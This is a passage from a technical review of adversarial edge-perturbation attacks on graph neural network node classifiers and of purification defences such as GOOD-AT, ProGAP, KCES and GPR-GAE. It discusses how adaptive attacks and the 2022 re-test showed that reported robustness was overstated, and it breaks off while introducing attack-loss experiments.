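Some later methods did better than Pro-GNN in the tests by Hou and colleagues. GARNET, a 2022 defence that learns a reduced-rank graph, classified 42.7% of the targets correctly under a local attack with a budget of 100%, compared with 4.0% for Pro-GNN. At a budget of 200%, GARNET's accuracy fell to 9.6%. Pro-GNN's history is a reason for caution about the 42.7% figure, because accuracy would also stay high if the attack handled GARNET's graph-learning step badly.

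*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example. It leaves the attacked edges in place and uses a generator to add synthetic labelled nodes, with their own edges, to give the classifier more reliable examples. The generator learns which observed edges to ignore, and the method applies a low-rank penalty to the generator's internal representation of the nodes. The classifier is SG-GSR, an existing robust model that refines the graph's structure.

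Wang and colleagues ran two adaptive versions of Metattack. In the first, the attacker knows the whole method and changes edges in the final graph, including those of the synthetic nodes. In the second, the attacker also computes gradients through the generator's choice of edges. That choice is all-or-nothing, so the attacker approximates its gradient in the way that Athalye and colleagues did for image preprocessors. The budget in both is the number of flips that equals 25% of the original graph's edges. Accuracy with RGDM and SG-GSR was as follows:

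| Graph | Standard Metattack | Adaptive, final graph | Adaptive, with edge-choice gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.1% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Citeseer | 75.3% | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Polblogs | 88.8% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| Pubmed | 88.6% | 87.2% | 86.3% |

The losses are small, and RGDM stayed 1.7 to 3.9 points ahead of SG-GSR alone in the adaptive tests. But the attacker in these tests acts only after the generator has produced its nodes. A poisoner would normally change the graph before the generator learns from it, and could then try to corrupt the synthetic nodes too. The tests leave out this part of the problem, which is what made Pro-GNN so laborious to attack. The gradients also don't pass through the full process that generates the nodes. Accuracy fell on all four graphs each time the attacker used more knowledge of the defence, so a more complete attack might well lower it further.

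## The 2022 re-test of seven defences

Most of the attacks on Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN in the last three sections come from one project, which Mujkanovic and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. They broke individual defences to find out how much of the robustness reported across the field was real, given that nearly everyone had tested with attackers who didn't know the defence.

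### Choosing and tuning the defences

The researchers first sorted 49 published defences by whether they improve the graph, the network's architecture or the way the network trains. Before running any attacks, they picked seven popular defences that together covered all three strategies. Because they chose first, readers have less reason to suspect that they attacked many defences and reported only the ones that broke.

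Four of the seven are the purifiers from the earlier sections. The others work differently:

- RGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions, gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC spreads each node's connections over a wider neighbourhood before taking its smooth median.
- GRAND penalises the model when its predictions differ between the randomly altered copies it trains on.

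The tests used two graphs, Cora ML and Citeseer. Citeseer is a citation graph with 2,110 papers and 3,668 edges. Every defence faced global and local attacks on each graph, both as evasion and as poisoning, for a total of eight combinations of graph and setting. The testers repeated the experiments on five random splits of the papers into training, validation and test sets, because results can depend on which papers have labels.

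Poor settings can make a good defence perform badly, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that made each defence more robust to adaptive attacks without changing its clean accuracy. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way so that no defence could beat it just by being tuned more carefully. If anything, this procedure favoured the defences, since people who deploy one usually can't tune it against the attack it will face.

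### The envelope curve

One attack may be the strongest at a small budget and another at a large one. To avoid relying on any single method, the testers combined all the attacks on a model into an envelope curve, which records the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Attack | No changes | 2% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
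| Gradient attack | 84% | 77% | 70% | 63% |
| Greedy attack | 84% | 75% | 71% | 66% |
| Graph transferred from another model | 84% | 80% | 73% | 62% |
| **Envelope** | **84%** | **75%** | **70%** | **62%** |

Each attack supplies one point on the envelope. A tester who ran only the greedy attack would have reported the right accuracy at the 2% budget but overstated it by four percentage points at 10%.

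Adding another attack can only lower the envelope or leave it unchanged, so adding adaptive attacks could not make the defences look better than before. The testers had to find out how much worse the defences would look.

### Turning the curve into a score

To compare many curves, Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced each one to a single number, the RAUC, based on the area under the curve. They counted only the area above the accuracy of a model that classifies each paper by its keywords, without the graph. Below that accuracy, using the edges gives worse results than leaving them out.

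Let $c(b)$ be the envelope's accuracy at budget $b$, let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the model that ignores the graph, and let $b_0$ be the budget at which the curve falls to $a_0$. Apart from a scaling factor,

$$\text{RAUC} \propto \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_0\big)\, db.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defended model has a clean accuracy of 84% and the model that ignores the graph scores 60%. If the defended model's accuracy falls in a straight line and reaches 60% at a budget of 10%, the area between its accuracy curve and the 60% line is $\tfrac12 \times 24 \times 10 = 120$. If a better attack brings accuracy down to 60% at a budget of 6%, the area is $\tfrac12 \times 24 \times 6 = 72$, which is 40% smaller.

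A 40% lower score can correspond to an accuracy drop of much less than 40 points. In this example, accuracy at a budget of 5% is eight points lower on the second line (64%) than on the first (72%).

The score also depends on clean accuracy. A purifier that starts at 82% and reaches 60% at the same budget of 10% has an area of 110, so its lower clean accuracy alone reduces the score by 8%. That seems reasonable, because the lost accuracy affects users every day, while they may never be attacked. However, the score ignores everything after the curve reaches the floor, so SVD-GCN's fall to 9% accuracy counts no more than a fall to just below the floor would.

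### The results

The defences' scores were about 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. Only two kept some advantage over it, and neither was one of the four purifiers.

The non-adaptive attacks in this comparison were stronger than the ones researchers typically used, so the gap between these results and the robustness reported in the original papers is probably larger than 40%.

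The order of the defences also changed between Cora ML and Citeseer, even though both are citation graphs of similar size in which most edges join papers of the same class. A ranking from a single graph is therefore weak evidence about which defence to use on a different kind of graph, such as a network of bank customers.

### Trying each attack on every model

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested whether the adaptive attacks won because they were designed for the model they attacked or because the testers had put more work into them. They took the strongest global attacks they had built for each model on Cora ML and ran them on all the others. Seven defences and the GCN, each tested under both evasion and poisoning, gave 16 comparisons.

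In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the attack built for the model under test did the most damage. If the intended target made no difference, a model's own attack would do the most damage about one time in eight, or in two of the 16. The same people built all of the attacks using much the same methods, so differences in effort can't easily explain the result.

This also shows why replacing the GCN with a more sophisticated surrogate isn't enough. An attacker who optimises against another defence has a better chance than one who optimises against a plain GCN, but defences have different weaknesses, so an attack designed for one usually misses some of the weaknesses of another.

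### What the uninformed tests had overstated

Uninformed tests can mislead in several ways at once. Suppose that a GCN and two filters get the following invented scores, where higher is better:

| Model | Uninformed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A | 160 | 80 |
| Filter B | 150 | 105 |

The filters lose 40% on average. The GCN loses nothing, because the uninformed attacks were designed for it.

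The most obvious error is in absolute robustness. Both filters withstand much less tampering than the middle column shows, so anyone relying on those figures would overestimate how much a system can tolerate.

The gain over having no defence, which is what matters when deciding whether to install a purifier, is even further off. Filter B's score falls by only 30%, but its lead over the GCN shrinks from 50 to 5, so it loses 90% of its apparent benefit. Filter A's lead of 60 becomes a deficit of 20. An average loss of 40% can therefore leave nearly half of the defences below the baseline.

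The ranking is also wrong, because Filter A looks better than Filter B but is actually worse. The losses in the re-test were very uneven, with SVD-GCN collapsing while others lost much less. If every defence had lost the same share of its score, the order would have survived and researchers could still use uninformed tests to choose between defences. Choosing the top scorer in an uninformed test may even make matters worse, because a defence can score highly either by being robust or by being especially good at removing the edges that one particular attack adds.

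### The collection of attacked graphs

Designing an adaptive attack can be slow, and many researchers won't do it. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore released the graphs their attacks had produced. *GPromptShield* reports that the collection has about 2,700 graphs, with budgets from 0% to 15% and versions for each of the five data splits.

To use the collection, the designer of a new defence trains it on the clean graph and runs it on the evasion graphs, then retrains it from scratch on each poisoned graph. The lowest accuracy at each budget forms an envelope curve, which the designer can compare with the GCN's. The test needs only the model's predictions, so having unusable gradients gives a purifier no advantage.

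Mujkanovic and colleagues call the collection a unit test, after the automatic checks that programmers run on their code, and say it offers only "a first glance" at robustness. A defence that fails has a weakness, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks, just as a program can pass its unit tests and still have bugs.

Likewise, a defence that fails on one of these graphs has a real weakness, whichever model the attack was designed for. Passing shows only that it resists attacks designed for eight other models. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the attack designed for a model did more damage to it than any attack designed for another model.

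SVD-GCN is the best example. If someone had invented it in 2023 and tested it on the graphs made for the other seven models, it would have looked fairly robust, because few of the attackers who made those graphs had any reason to route their edges through hubs.

The collection is also public and fixed, so a designer can adjust a defence until it does well on these graphs, or train an edge detector on them, without making the defence harder for a new attacker to break. A high score on the collection will therefore probably mean less over time.

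### Limits of the re-test

Both main test graphs are small, and linked papers in them mostly share a class. The results may not carry over to large graphs, where an attacker has far more edges to choose from, or to graphs where neighbours usually differ in class. Testing on larger graphs was limited because many of the defences would have needed too much memory or time.

Nearly all of the attacks changed only edges, not features, so the results probably overstate the robustness of purifiers that compare features. An attacker who could also edit keywords might give two unrelated papers a word in common, and Jaccard-GCN would then keep an edge it would otherwise have deleted.

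The testers also left out adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on graphs that an attack has altered, so their conclusion that most defences add little doesn't cover it. Gosch and colleagues examined it the following year.

The attacks probably varied in quality, so the ranking of the defences is less certain than the general finding that tests that didn't account for the defence overstated robustness. Better attacks could only strengthen that finding.

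### How later researchers have used it

Some later researchers followed the main advice and attacked their own defences. Lee and Park cite the re-test as evidence that purifiers based on fixed rules are highly vulnerable to carefully crafted attacks. They instead built a purifier that learns from data and tested it with an adaptive attack, described in a later section. The re-test only partly supports their preference for learning, because Pro-GNN also learns and did no better than a GCN, although Pro-GNN's designers chose by hand the properties that a clean graph should have. Hou and colleagues and the team behind RGDM also ran adaptive attacks on their own methods.

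Other researchers used the released graphs without building a new attack. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduces CSGNN, a network that adjusts the graph and the node features together from layer to layer. Its graph updates are designed so that the difference between a clean graph and an attacked one cannot grow. The paper treats the released graphs as a fourth type of attack, alongside Metattack, Nettack and random edges, and reports that CSGNN did better relative to a GCN than the other models it tested.

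This comparison favours CSGNN, because the collection contains graphs built specifically to defeat GRAND, Jaccard-GCN and the other defences in the re-test, but none built to defeat CSGNN. Only the older defences face attackers who know how they work. The same mismatch once made defences look better than a GCN. A fair comparison would also need an attack designed for CSGNN. The network trains by ordinary gradient descent, so an attacker could probably compute gradients through it easily.

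*GPromptShield* reports its results on the released graphs as robustness to adaptive attacks. The method keeps a pre-trained graph network fixed and learns small additions to the node features, called prompts, that are meant to counteract an attack. Its adaptive tests use graphs made to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. The researchers define an adaptive attack as one in which the attacker knows every detail of the defence, but the people who made these graphs in 2022 knew nothing about a method published years later.

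The results suggest that the attacked graphs were a mild test, because one version of the method was more accurate on some of them than on the clean graph. This version gets extra training labels from a model that ignores the graph. With one of the two pre-trained networks, it scored between 63% and 66% on all eight sets of attacked graphs. That was roughly 10 to 13 points below its clean accuracy of 75.9% on Cora ML, but above its clean accuracy of 59.7% on Citeseer. Some of this may be noise, since the method learned from only five labelled papers per class.

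The method's other version selects the nodes that need help by checking whether they have few neighbours, whether they differ from their neighbours, and whether a trained detector flags any of their edges. An attacker who knew about these checks could start by looking for harmful edges that trigger none of them. Nobody has published such an attack, so it isn't clear how much damage it would do.

Some researchers know about the warning but consider a different test more useful. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on attacks and defences. They repeat Mujkanovic and colleagues' complaint that graph researchers have yet to learn the "bitter lesson" of image classification, and they include a version of PRBCD that optimises against the defended model. But they exclude attacks crafted to get around a defence's core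 mechanism because, they argue, neither side knows the other's model or strategy in practice.

Ngo and colleagues tested GNNGuard on Cora against a non-adaptive PRBCD evasion attack that could change one edge per target. The GCN misclassified 32% of the targets, while GNNGuard misclassified only 8%. In the 2022 re-test, where the attackers had larger budgets and knew how GNNGuard worked, GNNGuard had no advantage over the GCN.

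## Scoring each edge for signs of attack: GOOD-AT, ProGAP and KCES

Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN each rely on a hand-picked property, such as similar neighbours or low rank. An attacker who knows the property can add edges that fit it. Li and colleagues conclude that a purifier shouldn't depend on any such property. Their method, GOOD-AT, generates its own attacks and trains detectors to tell the edges these attacks add from the original ones. They believe that similarity and rank capture only some of the differences between the two kinds of edge, and that a neural network can learn more of them from enough examples.

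They rejected adversarial training of the classifier itself. An attack can change a paper's citations so much that its correct label changes, but this training would still push the classifier towards the old label. Adversarial training suits images better because the attacker's noise blends into the picture, whereas a false edge is a separate object that the defender can delete.

### Training GOOD-AT on its own attacks

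GOOD-AT works as follows:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and freeze it.
2. Attack this GCN with PGD, using the tanh-margin loss.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's outputs for its two ends on the attacked graph, together with the original features of both ends.
4. Train a small neural network to separate the inserted edges from the original ones.
5. Repeat the attack and the training to get up to 20 detectors. PGD draws its final graph at random, so each detector trains on different false edges.
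6. When a new graph arrives, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, then run the frozen GCN on the rest.

The released code, *GOOD AT* (Li, Chen and colleagues), trains the detectors on attacks that change 30% of the edges, twice the largest budget in the published tests.

Deleting every edge that any single detector flags could remove many genuine edges. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine edges, independently of the others, 20 detectors would delete 18% of them. But accuracy on the clean Cora graph rose slightly, from 84.5% with five detectors to 85.3% with 20. Either the detectors flag few genuine edges, or they flag the same ones, or losing those edges does little harm to accuracy.

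More detectors also helped under attack. When PGD changed 15% of the edges, accuracy was 73.4% with five detectors and 76.8% with 20. That is still 8.5 points below the clean accuracy, even though the training examples also came from PGD.

### What a detector can learn from one attacker

All of GOOD-AT's training attacks target the same frozen GCN, and none is adapted to the detectors. On Cora, 20 attacks that each change 30% of the edges give at most about 30,000 examples, or 1% of the 3.1 million pairs of nodes. PGD also picks those pairs because they do the most harm to a plain GCN. An attacker who knows the detectors can search the other 99%, where the detectors have to extrapolate. The detectors' success against PGD doesn't show whether they classify those pairs correctly.

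*GPromptShield* repeats the case for learned detection, arguing that a detector trained on generated attacks doesn't depend on specific properties. Its method uses GOOD-AT's detectors for one of its three checks on nodes, but the other two still rely on hand-picked properties. Removing the part that uses the detectors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points in seven tests and raised it by 0.8 points in another. The attacks in those tests were Metattack and DICE, so the detectors helped only slightly even though the attackers didn't know about them.

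The argument is also incomplete because an attacker doesn't need a named property, such as similarity, to evade a trained detector. The detector is a function that the attacker can run and differentiate, so the attacker can look for pairs with a low detector score instead of pairs with a similarity above 0.1. Several of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 had also learned from examples of attacks.

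### Two attacks on GOOD-AT

Li and colleagues did attack their own detectors, giving the attacker full access to them. One attack allows only edges that no detector flags. The other adds the detectors' output to the PGD objective as a penalty, roughly

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \ell\big(f(A', X),\, y\big) - \lambda \sum_{e \in A' \setminus A} s(e),$$

where $s(e)$ is the detectors' score for an added edge and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about detection.

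Both attacks made GOOD-AT less robust, but they were weak even against an undefended GCN, which is the evidence for the trade-off mentioned in the first section. Li and colleagues hypothesise that this trade-off holds for an *ideal* detector, but they don't prove it. A detector trained on a sample of PGD's edges may be far from ideal.

Undetected attack edges that barely hurt a plain GCN also barely hurt the defended model if the detectors leave the genuine edges alone, because both models then receive the same graph. But the attacker may also be able to make the detectors delete genuine edges, in which case the result on the plain GCN is not good evidence of how the defended model will perform.

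In the plain-average example from the section on Jaccard-GCN, a target and its three genuine neighbours each score +1. If the attacker adds three edges to papers that score −0.5 and no detector flags them, the average is 2.5/7, or about 0.36, and the prediction stays correct. If the new edges also cause the detectors to flag the three genuine edges, the average without them is −0.5/4, or about −0.13, and the prediction flips.

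GOOD-AT could be open to this because its detectors use GCN outputs, which change when the attacker adds neighbours, although the original features in each edge's description should limit the effect. Neither of the two attacks rewards the attacker for the loss of genuine edges, but an attack on the complete model would. For this, the attacker could replace each all-or-nothing deletion with a weight of $1 - s(e)$ and compute gradients through the detectors and the classifier together.

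An attack that breaks SVD-GCN can leave a plain GCN almost unharmed. Li and colleagues ran several models on the attacked graphs from the 2022 re-test and scored each model with the RAUC. On Cora, a model that kept a GCN's clean accuracy at every attack budget would score 0.61. On the evasion graphs built against SVD-GCN, a plain GCN scored 0.58 and SVD-GCN scored 0.02.

GOOD-AT did very well in the same comparison, scoring between 0.54 and 0.58 on all eight sets of graphs, but none of those sets was built to defeat it. SVD-GCN also looked respectable on graphs made for other models, scoring 0.30 to 0.35, about the same as a GCN attacked directly (0.34). GOOD-AT's scores are much higher, but SVD-GCN's weakness showed up on graphs built to defeat it, and the comparison has no such test for GOOD-AT.

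Most gradient-based poisoners concentrate their changes around the training nodes. Li and colleagues' defence against poisoning therefore cuts the edges between training and test nodes, gives the test nodes provisional labels from a model that ignores the graph, and trains on the test nodes instead. Its scores were high, at 0.45 to 0.47 on every set of poisoned graphs for Cora. But Li and colleagues say an attacker can easily get around it by placing false edges between test nodes, although they found that spreading changes across the graph made the attack much less effective.

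### ProGAP: moving a detector to another graph

GOOD-AT needs new attacks and detectors for every graph. ProGAP, the purifier from *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, trains one detector on a large graph, either PubMed or a graph of Amazon products, and adapts it to other graphs. PGD again generates the false edges.

The detector gives each edge a score

$$d_{uv} = \alpha\, t_{uv} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{uv},$$

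where $t_{uv}$ comes from a small network much like GOOD-AT's and $s_{uv}$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features. The detector learns the mixing weight $\alpha$. A high score indicates a genuine edge, and ProGAP deletes edges that score below a threshold.

On a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector frozen and learns two prompts, which it adds to the features of vulnerable nodes. One prompt is for nodes with few neighbours and the other is for nodes that differ from their neighbours. Nodes connected mostly to such nodes also count as vulnerable. The detector uses the changed features, and ProGAP adjusts the prompts to lower the classifier's training loss.

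ProGAP uses a learned detector but still depends heavily on a hand-picked property, similarity. After Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, accuracy was 77.4% with the full detector, 65.7% without the similarity score and 62.8% without the trained network. An attacker who knows this could start with pairs of similar papers, as in the attacks on GNNGuard.

The table below gives accuracy under two kinds of poisoning. GraD is a gradient attack that takes the model's confidence into account. It had a budget of 50% of the edges and did not use ProGAP. The ProGAP figures under GraD are for the version trained on PubMed. The last two columns come from the test that ProGAP's designers call adaptive.

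| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, GraD | ProGAP, GraD | GCN, "adaptive" | ProGAP, "adaptive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 73.2% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 45.6% | 67.7% |
| Cora ML | 83.9% | 29.8% | 75.9% | 64.8% | 75.6% |
| PubMed | 84.0% | 76.3% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 84.6% |

ProGAP beat the GCN in both tests on all three graphs, although SVD-GCN did better than both under GraD on PubMed (81.3%). On Cora ML, ProGAP's lead over the GCN shrank from 46 points to 11. Its designers conclude that it withstands attackers with complete information about the defence.

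### Checking the claim of adaptive testing

To judge whether a test was adaptive, whatever it is called, a reader has to find out which model the attacker optimised against, how the search handled steps without useful gradients, what the budget was, and whether the attack did real damage.

The main doubt about ProGAP's test is whether the attacks were aimed at ProGAP itself. The threat model assumes an attacker with access to the detector, the prompts and the classifier, but the description of the experiment mentions attacks "targeting classical defenses". *GPromptShield*, which ProGAP's designers cite, uses almost the same words for its tests on ready-made graphs from the 2022 re-test, built to defeat older defences. If the phrase means the same in both papers, nobody optimised an attack against ProGAP for this test.

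*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* names the attack method as "Greedy-Grad-Descent", from the 2022 re-test, but does not explain how the attacker computes the necessary gradients through ProGAP. Deleting edges below a threshold gives zero gradients, and the choice of which nodes receive prompts depends on thresholds too. A poisoner would also have to account for how the prompts change when ProGAP learns them on the poisoned graph. An attacker can solve these problems, for example by replacing the thresholds with smooth functions, but a report of an adaptive attack should state which solutions the attacker used.

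The test also has no stated budget, so we can't tell whether the 75.6% accuracy on Cora ML was measured after a few changes or after thousands.

On PubMed, the attack did too little damage to reveal much. The undefended GCN scored 82.4% under evasion and 82.5% under poisoning, compared with 84.0% on the clean graph. ProGAP scored 84.0% under evasion, so it led the GCN by 1.6 points, about as much as the GCN lost to the attack. The weak effect on the GCN wouldn't matter if the attack had been designed for ProGAP and had hurt it badly, as happened with SVD-GCN, but ProGAP also lost very little.

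Other figures are odd too. GRAND scored 27.8% on Cora ML under both evasion and poisoning, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. That looks more like a model putting every paper in the same class than one fooled by an attacker. The GCN's results under evasion and poisoning differ by less than 0.7 points on every graph, so the testers may have used the same attacked graphs for both.

The pattern on Citeseer and Cora ML is more favourable to the claim, because the "adaptive" attack hurt the GCN much less than GraD did but hurt ProGAP slightly more. An attack designed for ProGAP could produce this pattern, but so could one designed for another purifier, since it would also avoid the most conspicuous edges. The results are good evidence that ProGAP resists attacks designed for other models, but they don't establish how well it resists attacks designed for it.

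### KCES: scoring edges without training

*KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025) needs no examples of attacks. It scores each edge by how much removing it changes a measure of how hard the graph is to learn. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and adds tests on larger graphs.

KCES averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN does, and scales the results to length 1. If $\tilde x_i$ is the result for node $i$, the similarity of two nodes is

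$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde x_i^\top \tilde x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

The complexity of a graph with $N$ nodes is then

$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}.$$

The labels $y$ come from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, so KCES doesn't need the true classes. The complexity is high when similar nodes have different labels. For two nodes whose averaged features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the complexity is 2.3 if both labels are +1 and 17.5 if one is +1 and the other −1. A false edge between classes can raise the complexity by mixing the features of unlike nodes.

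The score of an edge is the size of the change when KCES removes it:

$$\text{KC}(i,j) = \left|\text{GKC} - \text{GKC}_{-(i,j)}\right|.$$

KCES ranks the edges by this score and deletes a chosen share from the top.

The absolute value creates a problem, because an edge scores highly whether removing it makes the graph easier or harder to learn. The theory doesn't resolve this. It states that, for a very wide two-layer network and with high probability,

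$$\text{test error without edge } (i,j) \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{GKC}} + \sqrt{\text{KC}(i,j)} + \text{a small term}.$$

A higher score makes this bound larger, so the bound guarantees less about the graph after the deletion and gives no reason to delete high-scoring edges. The 2026 version acknowledges that the score has no direction and that high-scoring edges need not be harmful in a clean graph. The case for deleting them is therefore experimental. Metattack raised the scores on Cora and PubMed, and deleting the highest-scoring edges preserved accuracy better than deleting edges at random.

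### When accuracy under attack matches clean accuracy

With KCES, Metattack had almost no effect, even with a budget of 25% of the edges:

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, Metattack | KCES, clean | KCES, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.7% | 53.1% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| PubMed | 85.7% | 46.1% | 86.2% | 86.5% |
| Flickr (a social network) | 56.2% | 36.9% | 76.3% | 76.6% |

On PubMed and Flickr, KCES was slightly more accurate on the attacked graph than on the clean one. Jia and colleagues suggest that real graphs contain noisy edges, so pruning helps even without an attack. This is plausible for Flickr, where KCES raised accuracy on the clean graph by 20 points and random edge changes raised the plain GCN's accuracy from 56.2% to 62.8%.

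KCES's accuracy of 86.5% on PubMed under Metattack can't be its worst case, because an attacker with any budget can leave the graph unchanged, which gives 86.2%. The difference is small enough to be noise. The result shows that KCES neutralises the edges Metattack chooses, but not how it would perform against better-chosen ones.

KCES may also succeed partly by using the graph less. In their 2025 tests with Metattack on PubMed, Jia and colleagues pruned 75% of the edges. A PubMed paper has between four and five edges on average, so this leaves little more than one. The classifier then depends mostly on the paper's own features, which an edge attack can't change. The main comparison doesn't include a model that ignores the graph, which would show how much the remaining edges contribute.

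The tests used Metattack, Nettack, DICE, random changes, MINMAX and, for the larger arXiv graph, PRBCD. None of these attacks is described as using the KC score. According to the 2025 version, the attacker changed the graph before the defence was applied. PRBCD with a 10% budget still reduced accuracy with KCES from 69.3% to 58.6%, so KCES doesn't always achieve near-complete recovery, even against attackers who don't know the score.

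KCES would be unusually easy for an informed attacker to reproduce, because it has no trained weights. Its scores depend only on the graph, the features and the k-means labels, and the attacker's labels needn't match the defender's exactly. When Jia and colleagues varied the number of k-means groups from 2 to 30, accuracy on attacked Cora stayed between 79.9% and 81.3%. With the labels fixed, the complexity is differentiable, so an attacker using PGD could add a penalty for high scores.

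That attacker's main uncertainty is how many edges KCES will delete. The defender chooses a share between 10% and 90% by checking accuracy on validation nodes after the attack. The attacker would therefore need to add false edges that survive at several pruning levels, or rely on heavy pruning to remove enough genuine edges to do the damage.

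## Attacking a trained purifier through its gradients: GPR-GAE

Most of the purifiers so far contain a step that blocks or distorts an attacker's gradients, such as a threshold or a matrix decomposition. GPR-GAE, which Lee and Park presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, has no such step. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and passes the weights to the classifier without rounding them, so an attacker can compute gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Lee and Park ran this attack, and their purifier still performed much better than an undefended GCN.

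### Learning to repair random damage

GPR-GAE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct data from an internal representation. It receives a damaged graph and learns to restore the original. Each training round goes as follows:

1. Add random false edges, one and a half times as many as there are genuine edges.
2. Hide 20% of the genuine edges and 20% of the false ones.
3. Give each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest up to three times the smallest.
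4. Score all the genuine and false edges, and adjust the network so that genuine edges score closer to 1 and false ones closer to 0.

Training GPR-GAE requires no class labels, classifier or attack algorithm. GOOD-AT's detectors are instead trained on PGD attacks on a GCN, and those attacks cover about 1% of the node pairs in Cora. GPR-GAE trains for 2,000 rounds with new random false edges in each. On Cora, this means roughly 11 million edges drawn from 2.6 million pairs, so training includes most possible false edges several times. However, it doesn't include combinations of false edges that an attacker has chosen to work together.

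The network judges an edge using descriptions of the papers at its two ends. A GCN is poorly suited to producing these descriptions because averaging over a false edge makes the two papers look alike. Suppose two linked papers have no other neighbours and one feature each, +1 for one and −1 for the other. Averaging each paper with its neighbour gives 0 for both. Subtracting the neighbour's feature instead gives +2 and −2, which makes the mismatch easier to detect.

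GPR-GAE can learn to do either. It uses eight filters of a type called Generalized PageRank (hence GPR), which cover different ranges:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, B^m X W, \qquad B = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7.$$

$D$ holds the node degrees and $B^m$ passes features along paths of $m$ steps. The learned coefficient $\gamma_{k,m}$ can be negative, and the filter then subtracts the features from $m$ steps away. The network joins the outputs of all eight filters into one description of each paper and scores an edge from the descriptions of the two papers it connects. When Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, the purifier did poorly, especially under attack.

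At test time, GPR-GAE scores the edges, replaces their weights with the scores, and repeats this on the reweighted graph. It stops after five steps, or earlier if the weights have almost stopped changing. The running time Lee and Park give grows with the number of edges, not the number of node pairs, so the purifier apparently scores only existing edges and can't restore one that the attacker has deleted.

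They also tried a version that scores the edges once and deletes those that score below 0.1. It was slightly more accurate on clean Citeseer but lost more accuracy under a transferred attack.

### Gradients through five steps

If $A^{(t)}$ is the graph after $t$ purification steps and $A^{(0)} = A'$ is the attacked graph, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A'} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A^{(5)}} \cdot \frac{\partial A^{(5)}}{\partial A^{(4)}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^{(1)}}{\partial A'}.$$

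Standard software can compute every factor. The gradient also includes indirect damage. A false edge changes the descriptions of papers up to seven edges away, which can lower the scores of genuine edges, and the next purification step then starts from a worse graph.

However, the gradient largely misses the direct effect of adding an edge. PRBCD searches over weighted graphs, in which a candidate edge may have a weight of only 0.05. The first purification step replaces that weight with the purifier's score for the pair, say 0.4, and the old weight affects this score only through the descriptions of the papers. The classifier therefore receives an edge with a weight of around 0.4 whether the attacker's flip probability is 0.05 or 1.

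The attacker can fix this by multiplying each score by the edge's weight in $A'$ after every step. Every edge in a finished graph has a weight of 1, so the modified purifier gives the same output there as the real one. The problem follows from the published update rule, but Lee and Park don't discuss it, so it isn't clear whether their attack allowed for it. If it didn't, a corrected attack could do more damage.

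### The adaptive test

Lee and Park tested evasion attacks in the inductive setting, so the purifier couldn't succeed by memorising the test graph. They used PRBCD and its variant LRBCD, which limits the changes at each node. Both attacks ran for 400 rounds, and PRBCD then ran for another 100 to refine its last block of candidates.

They calculated the budget from the degrees of the test nodes. On Cora, a 50% budget is about 264 edge changes, which is 5% of the graph's edges, or roughly one change per test node.

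The table gives accuracy on Cora. GPRGNN, a classifier with one filter of the same type as GPR-GAE's, was the most robust of the adversarially trained models tested.

| Model | Clean | PRBCD, 10% | PRBCD, 25% | PRBCD, 50% | LRBCD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% | 40.5% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% | 62.8% |
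| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% | 75.6% |

With the largest budget, the purifier more than doubled the GCN's accuracy under PRBCD, and it beat adversarial training by almost 16 points on GPRGNN. The GCN lost no accuracy on clean data, and the largest such loss among all the classifiers Lee and Park tried on Cora was 0.9 points.

The GPR-GAE paper doesn't report results for a classifier that ignores the graph. In tests by Jin and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, such a classifier scored 62.1% and 65.0% on Cora, although with different data splits. So at a 50% budget, the purified graph may have been no more useful than no graph. Purification still did much better than the undefended GCN, which the attacked graph pushed towards wrong predictions.

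### The best loss for attacking a purifier

Lee and Park tried eight attack losses and three block sizes (10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 candidate edges). They ran this search once on GPRGNN with their purifier and once on the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

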